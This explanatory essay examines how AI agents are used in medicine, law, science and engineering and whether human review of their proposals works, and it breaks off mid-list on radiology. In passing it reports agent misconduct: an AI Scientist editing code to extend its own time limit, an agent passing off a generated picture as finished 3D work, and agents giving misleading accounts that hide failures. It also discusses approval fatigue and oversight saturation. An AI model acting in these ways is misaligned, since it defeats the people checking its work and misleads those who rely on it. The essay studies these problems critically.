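# AI agents in science, law, medicine and engineering, and human judgment of what they propose

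## What AI agents do inside professional institutions

An AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text) connected to tools, files and other software so that it can break a goal into steps and carry them out. Hospitals, courts, law firms, laboratories and engineering organisations have begun to use agents for tasks such as reading a patient's record, sorting court filings, analysing an experiment or drafting a design. In most of these settings, a professional is still supposed to decide what happens next. People disagree about whether this is the right division of labour, partly because they disagree about what agents can do and how much of an agent's work a person can really check.

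### Agents, chatbots and older software

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a message and waits for the next one, an agent receives a goal and keeps working toward it. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) describes this process as a loop. The agent takes in part of its surroundings (a file, a web page, a screenshot), updates its memory, writes a plan and uses one of its tools. The result feeds into the next round. The agent's memory at each step depends on its previous memory, what it has just observed, its last plan and the result of its last action, so an early mistake can affect everything after it.

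A lawyer who asks a chatbot how to answer a contract claim gets a page of text. An agent given the same question might search the firm's files, open the contract, look up the relevant cases, draft the reply and, if it has permission, email it. Butler (2026), in *How to evolve toward agentic AI in legal settings*, reports a similar contrast from Ankita Upadhyay of the information company Thomson Reuters, that generative AI gives an answer while agentic AI takes an action. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, add that the person who hands over the task also hands over discretion, the judgment about which procedure to follow.

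Professionals were using advice from computers long before AI agents. A typical clinical decision-support system compares a store of if-then rules with the patient's record. For example, if the patient takes drug X and the doctor orders drug Y, it shows a warning. Some early systems were rather good. One for diagnosing abdominal pain, which went into operation at a Leeds hospital in 1971, reportedly got 91.8% of cases right, against 79.6% for the clinicians. But diagnostic systems of this kind never spread far, partly because a doctor had to stop work, switch to a separate program and re-enter the data. According to Ardic (2026), clinical agents extend this older software by planning towards a goal, using tools and changing course when an intermediate result calls for it.

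### What an institution adds

An institutional workflow is the fixed sequence of records, checks and approvals an institution uses to reach a decision. In a hospital, for instance, a doctor enters a prescription in the patient's record, a pharmacist checks it, and a nurse confirms the patient's identity before giving the drug. Some of these steps are gates, where work stops until a person clears it or it passes a test. Some steps also require sign-off, in which a named person formally approves the work and becomes answerable for it.

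The same AI output can have very different effects depending on where it appears. In a chat window, "This dose looks too high" is a remark, but in a prescribing system that holds the order until someone responds, it delays treatment and leaves a record that a court may read years later.

Software developers can also build gates into the agent's own program. Arunkumar and colleagues describe a shift in this direction, in which developers fix the stages of a task and the permitted moves between them, add checkpoints and human approvals, and leave the smaller decisions to the model.

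### Options, inconsistencies and consequences

Here, a proposal is anything an AI submits to a professional for acceptance, such as an option, a warning, a draft or a forecast. Most proposals involve one of three kinds of contribution.

An agent can suggest options. Say a laboratory finds that a strain of bacteria survives an antibiotic that should kill it. The agent searches the published literature and the laboratory's own sequencing data and returns five hypotheses, each with an experiment that would test it. One hypothesis might be that the bacteria pump the drug out, and another that a mutation has altered the molecule the drug attacks. The scientist still has to choose which experiment to spend the next month and the remaining budget on.

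An AI agent can also flag inconsistencies. Suppose a doctor prescribes amoxicillin, a penicillin, to a patient whose records mention a bad reaction to penicillin in childhood. Rule-based software catches this if someone entered the allergy in the proper field. A language model may catch it even when the reaction is mentioned only in an old letter. AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' entries in Kenyan clinics, does broadly this kind of work. The flag doesn't establish that the patient is allergic, since many people whose records list a penicillin allergy don't have one.

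An agent can also simulate the consequences of an action. For example, a grid operator may want to open a switch so that a crew can repair a power line. The current from that line will spread over neighbouring lines, and one of them may overheat. The agent sets up and runs the calculation in the operator's network software, and might report that a neighbouring line would then carry 96% of its safe load. Whether that is too close to the limit depends on how far the operator trusts the simulation and how bad a blackout would be compared with a late repair.

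That last comparison is a question of normative weight, meaning how much a consideration should count in a decision, as opposed to whether it is true or how likely it is. In medicine, for example, two patients might consider the same hand operation, which relieves pain but carries a 2% risk of lasting numbness in the fingertips. One is a professional violinist and declines, while the other can no longer sleep because of the pain and accepts. They agree about the risk, and a more precise forecast wouldn't resolve their difference. Both choices are reasonable, because numb fingertips would end the violinist's career but only annoy the other patient.

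Such weights are easy to miss in technical work. Passi and Singh point out that when a scientific paper reports that researchers "removed outliers", the phrase can hide consequential judgments about which measurements counted as errors and how much variation the result could tolerate. An agent that cleans the data makes those judgments along the way, and may never present them to the scientist as proposals.

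### Where a person can step in

A lawyer who asks an agent to answer a motion (a formal request the other side has made to the court) has four chances to intervene.

Before the agent starts, the lawyer sets the goal, chooses which client files it may open and decides which actions need permission. Passi and Singh call this steering. Steering works only if the agent stays within those limits. Passi and Singh cite the "AI Scientist", which Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to extend the limit by editing the code instead of making the experiments faster. Such a limit is much more useful if the agent cannot change it.

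While the agent works, the lawyer can read its plan and running log, and can stop it. But delegating saves little effort if the lawyer has to check every action. Agents also act quickly enough that a small error can spread through several connected systems before anyone notices.

When the agent proposes a draft, the lawyer becomes the reviewer and must accept, change or reject it. Most people have this review in mind when they speak of a human in the loop, an arrangement in which a person must act before the AI's proposal takes effect. The review can happen only if the workflow holds the draft until the lawyer has acted. Butler warns that agents can send messages to clients, file documents or update records based on faulty reasoning before any human looks.

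After the decision, someone can use the agent's log to reconstruct what happened, correct the filing and tighten the permissions. This may be too late to help this client, but it can protect later clients.

Passi and Singh argue that these chances aren't enough for effective oversight, which also requires adequate knowledge of what the system can and can't do, a sufficient view of its actions, and real control over its behaviour. On their account, a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

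### How capable agents are at paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more direct measures of whether agents can do professional work. It contains 240 projects, mostly past work bought from experienced freelancers, in fields such as architecture, product design, video production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the largest took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000. An agent receives the client's brief and input files and returns a finished product, which human evaluators compare with the professional's. The agent passes if its work satisfies the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work.

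In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. On 9 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The model passed on 41.3% of projects, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The other models in that comparison scored about half that or less, including Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

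Better test conditions explain some of the rise. The earliest agents had one hour per project. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, more professional software, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. But Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that a model tested after an early round of such upgrades, with a much longer time limit, still scored only 4%. Most of the gain since then probably comes from better models.

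The index is good evidence that an agent can now often turn a clear written brief into finished, skilled work, but the 41.3% figure is less informative about hospitals or courts than it might seem. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required interaction with other people, and Brand and Burnham observe that every task is a single self-contained request, outside any firm's policies and processes. The index therefore does not measure whether an agent can work out what a frightened patient wants or get a drawing approved by three departments. The projects also lean towards visual and audio work, because evaluators had to be able to inspect the results in a web viewer.

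Checking an agent's work can be hard. One project called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture. The Center for AI Safety found that the agent had made it with an image generator, while the 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. A reviewer who looked only at the picture would have missed this. The center also built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators, and the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.25%.

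### How far agents have entered routine use

Surveys show that most doctors and lawyers now use AI of some kind. Far fewer organisations use agents, and headline figures tend not to distinguish agents from other AI.

In medicine, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covers 1,692 US physicians who responded in January and February 2026. It found that 72% used at least one AI application. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care (39%), and 28% used AI to document visits, charts or billing codes. Only 17% used it to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. Little of this use necessarily involves an agent. Ardic found that research on clinical agents consists mainly of technical validation studies, proof-of-concept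 systems and conceptual frameworks, with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine care.

Lawyers report heavier use. Of more than 700 who answered the survey in Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026), 83% use AI at work. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) puts the share of law-firm attorneys who use it three or more times a week at 47%, up from 27% a year earlier. Agents are another matter. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) draws on more than 1,500 professionals in law, tax, risk and government, of whom 15% said that their organisation uses agentic AI, against 40% for generative AI. A further 53% said that theirs was planning or considering it. (The institute's parent company sells AI tools to these professions, so it has an interest in the trend.)

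Some courts already use agents more extensively than most law firms do. In Palm Beach County, Florida, an agent identifies the type of each document an attorney files, extracts the data and routes the document onward. This sorting is very different from deciding cases. Butler reports that the county has processed up to 5 million documents this way, and that the clerks who used to do the job moved to more complex and better-paid posts.

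Comparable figures for laboratories and engineering firms are hard to find. Passi and Singh did fieldwork with a computational biology team that gives coding agents well-defined laboratory tasks and then examines their outputs and logs. Some agents appeared to finish a task but had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. The fieldwork covers one team's tests in detail and doesn't measure how widely laboratories use agents. In engineering, Anthropic reports that its newest models designed three working electronic devices from scratch in pre-release testing. This is evidence of the models' ability, but it is little evidence of what engineering firms do day to day.

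### Four views on dividing the work

- AI should propose and a professional should decide, because the professional knows the case, can weigh what matters in it and answers for the result.
- Human review is often a false safeguard, since reviewers may lack the time, information or authority to catch errors and still take the blame for them.
- AI should act alone on the cases or steps where it does better than people, because a human check there costs time and can make the outcome worse.
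- Some judgments should stay wholly human however accurate AI becomes, because it matters who makes them as well as whether they are correct.

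## The view that AI should propose and a professional should decide

On this view, an agent may do most of the reading, searching and drafting, but a professional who knows the case must judge its proposals before they take effect. Several professions officially take roughly this position. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association's 2026 framework counts clinical judgment among a physician's lasting responsibilities. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems. US federal courts hold lawyers responsible for the filings they sign, even if software drafted them. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator drafts awards, but a human arbitrator must approve them.

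Clinicians mostly agree with this view, at least in general terms. *Agentic AI in medicine* (KevinMD, 2026) calls for high-risk agents to remain supervised by clinicians who can override them. In a poll by Sermo, a social network for physicians, 99% of respondents agreed that physicians should have the final say over AI-assisted recommendations, and 53% chose mandatory physician review as the most important safeguard. But they disagreed about how far review should extend. Only 42% thought a physician should always review an AI's recommendation before a patient sees it, while 49% would let some go directly to patients in low-risk or very specific circumstances.

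Four separate arguments support the view. Better models would weaken some of them more than others.

### Facts that are not in the record

A professional often knows things that nobody has written down. *The Most Important Thing AI Can't Do in Medicine* (Chida, 2026) describes a patient with abdominal pain and constipation. Chida, then a medical student, suspected irritable bowel syndrome. The supervising physician asked the same questions, noticed that the patient was looking at the ground, and told her she seemed worried. The patient then said that her sister had just been diagnosed with stage 4 colon cancer.

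Irritable bowel syndrome was still the most likely diagnosis, but the rest of the visit changed to include the patient's fears and her future cancer screening. An agent working from the student's notes could have named the right condition and missed most of what she needed.

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School make a broader version of this argument in a commentary covered by UVA Research News in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases. But they argue that choosing a treatment is different because it depends on the patient's other illnesses, social circumstances and goals, and because the trials behind a guideline often enrolled people unlike the patient. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often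 good medicine," they write. For example, the recommended drug may require weekly blood tests when the patient lives three hours from the clinic and cannot drive.

This argument is strong when someone has to realise there is something to ask about. It's much weaker for checking a dose against a patient's kidney function, where the relevant facts are usually in the file. An agent that listened to Chida's consultation would also have heard about the sister, once the physician had drawn it out. And the argument holds only if the professional knows things the agent doesn't, which may not be true of a night doctor who has never met the patient.

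### Different errors

If people and machines make different mistakes, each can catch some of the other's. Suppose an agent misses 5% of dangerous drug interactions and a pharmacist working alone misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated, the two together will miss 0.5% of the interactions (0.05 × 0.10), a tenth of what the agent would miss alone.

More generally, the share of errors that gets through is the agent's miss rate multiplied by the reviewer's miss rate *on the cases the agent missed*, which may be far higher than the reviewer's usual miss rate. If the pharmacist trusts the agent's all-clear and so misses 60% of the interactions that the agent missed, 3% get through, and the pharmacist has caught only 40% of the agent's errors. Both may also miss the same interaction for other reasons, such as a record that omits one of the patient's drugs.

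The calculation also leaves out the harm a reviewer can do by rejecting a correct proposal. A second opinion helps overall only if the errors it removes outweigh the errors it adds.

### Unpredictable failures

There is good evidence that models still make mistakes that most people wouldn't. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people can answer with common sense or ordinary perception. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, which shows whether a model that gets one right also gets the other three right.

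The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants within a family, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 86%. All five scored 100% when success in any of four attempts counted, so they mostly had the ability but did not apply it consistently. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the tested models, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

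A senior engineer who checks a junior's work can usually concentrate on the difficult parts. But the difficulty of a task for a person is a poor guide to where an AI agent will make mistakes. An agent might get the stress calculation right and misread a label on the drawing. Someone who understands the project has a decent chance of noticing the misread label, if they look.

The 86% figure is not an error rate for professional work, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from seed questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, and they tested single answers rather than agents with tools. Consistency is also a harder standard than being right once. If each try were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would be right four times running only about 89% of the time, and people's scores would drop under that standard too. But institutions need consistency,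 because a check that works 98% of the time fails 20 times in every thousand uses.

Unpredictable errors also make the reviewer's job harder. If an error can be anywhere, the reviewer has to read even the easy parts carefully, which uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### Someone who can be questioned

When a court refuses someone bail or a hospital refuses someone an operation, that person will want to know why. According to this argument, the institution owes them an answer from someone who made the decision, can reconsider it and will face consequences if it was careless. A model can produce reasons on request, perhaps clearer ones than a hurried doctor would give. But those reasons may not describe what led to the output, and a model has no professional licence that could be revoked for carelessness.

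Parsons and Rodman call this accountability the clinician's enduring role, which AI can't take over however accurate it becomes. They also think having a stake leads to better decisions. A clinician who expects to see the patient again, for example, will consider which choices would preserve the relationship if things went badly. That seems plausible, but a stake can also distort judgment, as when a doctor orders an unnecessary scan mainly to avoid a lawsuit. The argument for having someone to question doesn't depend on whether accountability improves accuracy, so better models would weaken it least.

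Patients appear to want this kind of oversight. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a Gallup poll, published in November 2026, in which over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, but only if a clinician could review and override them. Primary care clinicians underestimated this openness, according to *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026). Only 36% believed that their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, about 20 percentage points below the patients' own figure.

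*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini et al., 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Respondents were generally open to AI for tasks from scheduling to diagnosis, provided that a human reviews the work. But 47% expected AI to worsen relationships between patients and doctors, while 10% expected it to improve them. According to Fingerlakes1.com's *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), 60% would be uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment. Heath (2026), in *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools*, interprets the survey as showing discomfort with AI diagnosis even when a human is involved.

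The polls probably differ partly because of their wording, since "relied on" suggests a doctor who defers to the AI, while "review and override" suggests one who remains in charge. Both surveys are decent evidence that people value human oversight, but they can't show that it makes care safer. A clinician who could override the AI but never did would still meet Gallup's condition.

### What people in healthcare would delegate

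*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people in the United States who build, introduce or use healthcare AI, about what limits they would set on it. The interviews took place between August and December 2025 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes each. The group included physicians, a nurse practitioner and a startup's chief executive, but it leaned towards AI researchers and developers. The study is useful for the reasons people gave for their opinions, but the sample is too small and selective to show how common each opinion is.

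The participants were most willing to delegate documentation, billing, scheduling and prior authorisation (getting an insurer's approval before treatment). They also accepted tools that find relevant information or suggest possible diagnoses, as long as a clinician approves the result. One participant described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulation, a treatment that uses electrodes implanted in the brain. The assistant cut the clinician's time per patient from 15 minutes to five, and the clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect.

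They would not delegate autonomous diagnosis, complex, multi-step clinical reasoning or real-time intervention in acute care, partly because the systems could give inconsistent answers. A professor of medicine had asked a multi-agent system which clinical trials a particular patient could join, and it sometimes listed four and sometimes none. The professor thought a moderate error rate might be tolerable in outpatient primary care, where a follow-up visit allows correction, but not in an emergency room, where many decisions are irreversible.

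Some of them worried even about using AI for paperwork. The startup's chief executive warned that if AI wrote patient histories into permanent records without review, some mistakes would eventually do serious harm. A wrongly recorded allergy, for instance, can affect prescriptions for years.

These interviews are old by the standards of AI. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply since then, and some of the complaints about reliability probably apply less now. The participants' concerns about liability don't depend on model quality in the same way. One participant said a surgeon may not trust the tool because surgeons "are on the hook".

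### The "AI resident"

*From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai and colleagues, November 2026) applies this view to hospital work. To reduce the attention that clinicians lose to fragmented software and repetitive digital work, it proposes an "AI resident", named after the junior doctors who work under supervision. The agent would operate inside the hospital's existing workflow and prepare packages of low-risk work that follow a set protocol. Each package would link back to its sources, and a clinician would review it.

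Before a diabetes clinic, for example, such an agent might collect each patient's latest blood results, list overdue tests and draft the orders for them. The clinician could click on any number to see the laboratory report it came from. This makes checking much quicker than with an unsourced summary, but the links won't reveal a result the agent left out.

The proposal excludes high-risk work and work that no protocol covers from the agent's role, and the agent may not treat its own package as a final decision. Zhai and colleagues also want "cognitive friction" at high-risk transitions, where the system should make the clinician stop and think. For example, the software could require the clinician to type a reason, instead of clicking "approve", before a draft becomes an order for a blood thinner. Elsewhere the clinician is "on the loop", supervising and able to intervene but not required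 to approve every step.

This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it depends on someone sorting the work correctly first. The patient histories that worried the startup's chief executive would count as low-risk documentation on most lists. *From digital servitude to AI residents* is an opinion article, so hospitals would still need to test whether the added friction makes clinicians think or just gives them another box to fill in.

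### Time, skill and independence

All of this assumes that reviewers can judge what the agent gives them. They first need enough time. If an agent prepares 100 packages a day and each takes three minutes to check properly, the clinician has five hours of checking a day. One of the people Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed thought that "verification is probably a bigger bottleneck than generation". Faster agents would make this worse unless their work also became easier to check.

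Reviewers also need skill, both in their own field and in judging AI output. Yesil reports that 89% of healthcare providers had used AI in the past year but only 20% had received formal training in it. Training may not be enough. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, in which all 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its answers. Those whose AI gave flawed advice in three of six cases averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received accurate advice throughout. Existing skill may also fade. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned about skill loss.

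Independence means, in part, that the reviewer forms their own judgment instead of letting the proposal settle it. Otherwise, the pharmacist in the earlier calculation misses whatever the agent missed. Parsons and Rodman similarly think accountability is real only when the clinician "still reasons about the decision".

A reviewer must also be free to reject what the AI proposes. That's difficult for a junior lawyer whose firm has promised the client a same-day answer, or for a doctor whose hospital counts overrides as delays. Liability can add to the pressure, because US malpractice law, as Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe it, holds physicians responsible whether they follow a harmful AI recommendation or ignore a helpful one. A physician may then choose whatever is easiest to defend later, even when another option would be better for the patient.

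Ardic describes human oversight as a safeguard for deployment rather than a capability of the agent. So a hospital that buys a more accurate agent still has to give reviewers the time and training to check its proposals and the authority to reject them.

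## The view that human review is often a false safeguard

Critics of human review doubt that many institutions will give reviewers the time, training and authority they need. They also argue that working with agents makes reviewers worse at checking what the agents propose. If the critics are right, a professional's sign-off may reassure patients and clients without protecting them.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make this argument about AI agents in detail in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer." Their position paper brings together other people's research, much of it on older kinds of automation, and some steps of the argument have better evidence than others.

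### How review wears out

The person who reviews an agent's work is usually also the person using it. A lawyer who wants a draft by four o'clock must also approve the agent's actions, judge its sources and foresee what could go wrong, all of which delay the draft. Institutions often split these roles when people do the work. In a hospital, for example, the pharmacist who checks a prescription isn't the doctor who wrote it.

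Reviewers also have too much to read, because an agent's run leaves behind plans, reasoning, tool calls and intermediate files. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log. Reading it would probably take longer than working out the answer from a list of birthplaces and a map. Reviewers can't safely rely on the agent's own summary instead, because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did, including ones that hide a failure.

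Approval then becomes routine. The agent asks for permission, the user agrees, nothing bad happens, and after fifty rounds the user has stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure is limited evidence of fatigue, because most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and even a careful user would approve nearly all of them.

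Still, the companies that build agents take the problem seriously. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in submissions to a US government consultation. (Anthropic has an interest in this claim, because it also uses it to argue for fewer prompts.) Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to cause this fatigue deliberately. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that "oversight saturation", where agents work faster than people can review, can begin long before any visible failure. An institution may not notice the problem during that time, because its records show only that somebody approved every step.

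Reviewers may lose skill over time because they no longer do the work themselves. They can also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening in the task. After a month of using an agent, a programmer may still be excellent but no longer know what is in the code. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed automatic tests.

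The last step is the most speculative. Developers train models partly on people's reactions to the models' output. If tired reviewers approve whatever has a confident summary, training may reward confident summaries without anyone intending it, and reviewers will be more likely to approve the next model's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop, and their evidence is mostly indirect, such as findings that users prefer models that flatter them. A developer could break the loop by comparing approvals with an independent measure of whether the work was right.

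### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) set out much of this argument for industrial plants and aircraft. In the plants Bainbridge described, a computer ran the process while an operator watched, ready to take over. The designers automated the work because they thought people were unreliable, but they left those same people the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, including emergencies.

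An operator who takes over in an emergency needs more skill than usual but has had less practice. The operator also has to know what the plant has been doing. People who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time for that. Constant watching doesn't solve the problem, because even highly motivated people can't watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve it either, because they can copy down a number without taking it in.

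*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a crash that fits this pattern. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, where pilots monitor more than they fly. One of them kept pulling the nose up, although pilots need to lower it to recover from a stall. The plane hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Lack of practice was probably only part of the cause, because the stall warning stopped when the stall was at its worst and sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct it.

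Bainbridge also wrote that operators are given "an impossible task" when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than they do, and then asks them to judge whether its decisions are good.

This argument is fairly persuasive for forecasts, because a judge who predicts reoffending less accurately than a program will struggle to tell which of the program's predictions are wrong. But some checks are much easier than the work. A lawyer needs a few minutes to confirm that a precedent exists and supports the argument, even though an agent might need an hour to find it. Bainbridge also thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure, and a lawyer with a day to review a draft is much better placed than an operator facing an alarm. So I expect the ironies to matter most for people who supervise agents in real time.

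### What a review requirement makes acceptable

A rule that requires human review can also do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and related texts. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that an official be able to override the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green found little evidence that people can provide the protection these policies assume. People often accept an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice.

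One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested in the next two years. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and a judge's involvement doesn't make it good enough to justify that influence.

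Better reviewers would address only part of Green's objection. If a city shouldn't use facial recognition to watch its residents at all, reviewers who catch false matches just make the programme easier to defend.

Most of Green's evidence predates language-model agents and concerns risk scores and similar predictions. Not all of it shows human review failing. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

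### When a pause button fails

Passi and Singh name four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the agent, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and intervention. Intervention means stepping in soon enough to stop or fix a failure, and it depends on the other three.

Suppose a clinic manager asks an agent to merge duplicate patient records. The agent treats records with the same surname and date of birth as one person, so it merges the records of twin sisters, one of whom is allergic to penicillin. The manager doesn't know about this rule and sees only "412 of 900 complete" on the screen. The software has no setting to make the agent ask before it merges records with different first names. The pause button works, but the manager has no reason to press it. If the agent had listed the pairs with different first names before merging them, the manager could have spotted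 the twins in seconds.

Passi and Singh think developers favour buttons and prompts partly because these are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. More reliable agents won't necessarily solve this, since people become complacent when a system nearly always works. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents that take irreversible actions. For example, a law firm can't unsend a confidential memo that its agent has emailed to the other side.

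### The moral crumple zone

When review fails, the reviewer may still get the blame. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but the person who takes the blame protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

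The operators did make the accident much worse, as Elish accepts. But other people had designed the control room and kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Green describes something similar in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, and the technology companies blamed the people using their product. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

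Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer took the blame. By the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the software. Nor is every professional who takes the blame a moral crumple zone. A lawyer who had time to look up a citation, knew that the agent sometimes invented them and signed anyway had plenty of control. The term fits better when a hospital gives a doctor 20 seconds per summary and then disciplines the doctor for missing an error.

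### Is poor review better than none?

One objection to this view is that even a poor check catches something. In a test described by the software vendor Hyrax, people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, but all 1,053 would have run without any check.

I think this objection is right if nothing else changes and reviewers don't also reject too much good work. Critics reply that other things do change, because institutions use agents more widely when they expect people to review the work. Suppose a hospital would let an unreviewed agent send 1,000 appointment letters a month, and 2% of them, or 20, contain errors. With a doctor approving everything, the hospital is willing to give the agent 10,000 documents a month, including medication instructions. If the error rate stays the same and the doctors catch 14% of the errors, 172 get through, and some of them are more dangerous. The hospital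 also gets ten times as much work done, so the expansion might still be worthwhile. But it would have chosen to expand believing that its doctors were catching nearly every error.

Another objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, which are much harder to keep up with. Some evidence does suggest adaptation. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. These users may be learning where to look, but how often they interrupt doesn't show whether they do so at the right moments.

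None of these critics wants to remove people from oversight. Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to design the work around what reviewers can take in. Passi and Singh consider users necessary, but want the companies that build and deploy agents to share the burden. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that their proposed form of review works before they adopt an algorithm, and would ban some uses outright.

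*Regulating AI Agents* points out that effective oversight can undermine the autonomy that makes an agent worth using. An institution that can't accept this loss of autonomy for a given task will have to do without the agent or let it act alone.

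## The view that AI should act alone where it does better

For some tasks, letting the agent act alone may be safer as well as cheaper. Reviewers sometimes reject correct proposals, so their review can do more harm than good. In some medical trials, AI alone matched or beat clinicians who were using it.

Review also takes up professionals' time. Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 repeat prescriptions and a doctor spends two minutes checking each one. Ten are wrong, and the doctor catches five. The checking takes about 33 hours, or nearly seven hours for each error caught, and in that time the doctor could have seen 100 patients for 20 minutes each. The checking was worthwhile if the five errors could have killed someone, but probably not if they were prescriptions renewed despite an overdue cholesterol test.

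People who have no professional to turn to have the most to gain from AI that acts alone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. An agent that has to wait for a doctor's approval helps these patients much less, because they don't have a doctor.

### Separate roles in radiology

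Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argued for role separation in a July 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. Role separation means giving some cases or steps entirely to AI and others entirely to people. Radiologists more often use AI as an assistant, reading a scan alongside the software's findings. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that this arrangement often underperforms because radiologists sometimes defer too much to the AI and sometimes dismiss its correct findings.

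The editorial proposes three ways to split the work, which RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises:

- **AI first:** the AI does the opening part of the job, such as gathering the relevant history from the patient's record, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- **Doctor first:** the radiologist makes the diagnosis, and the AI writes the report and suggests follow-up.
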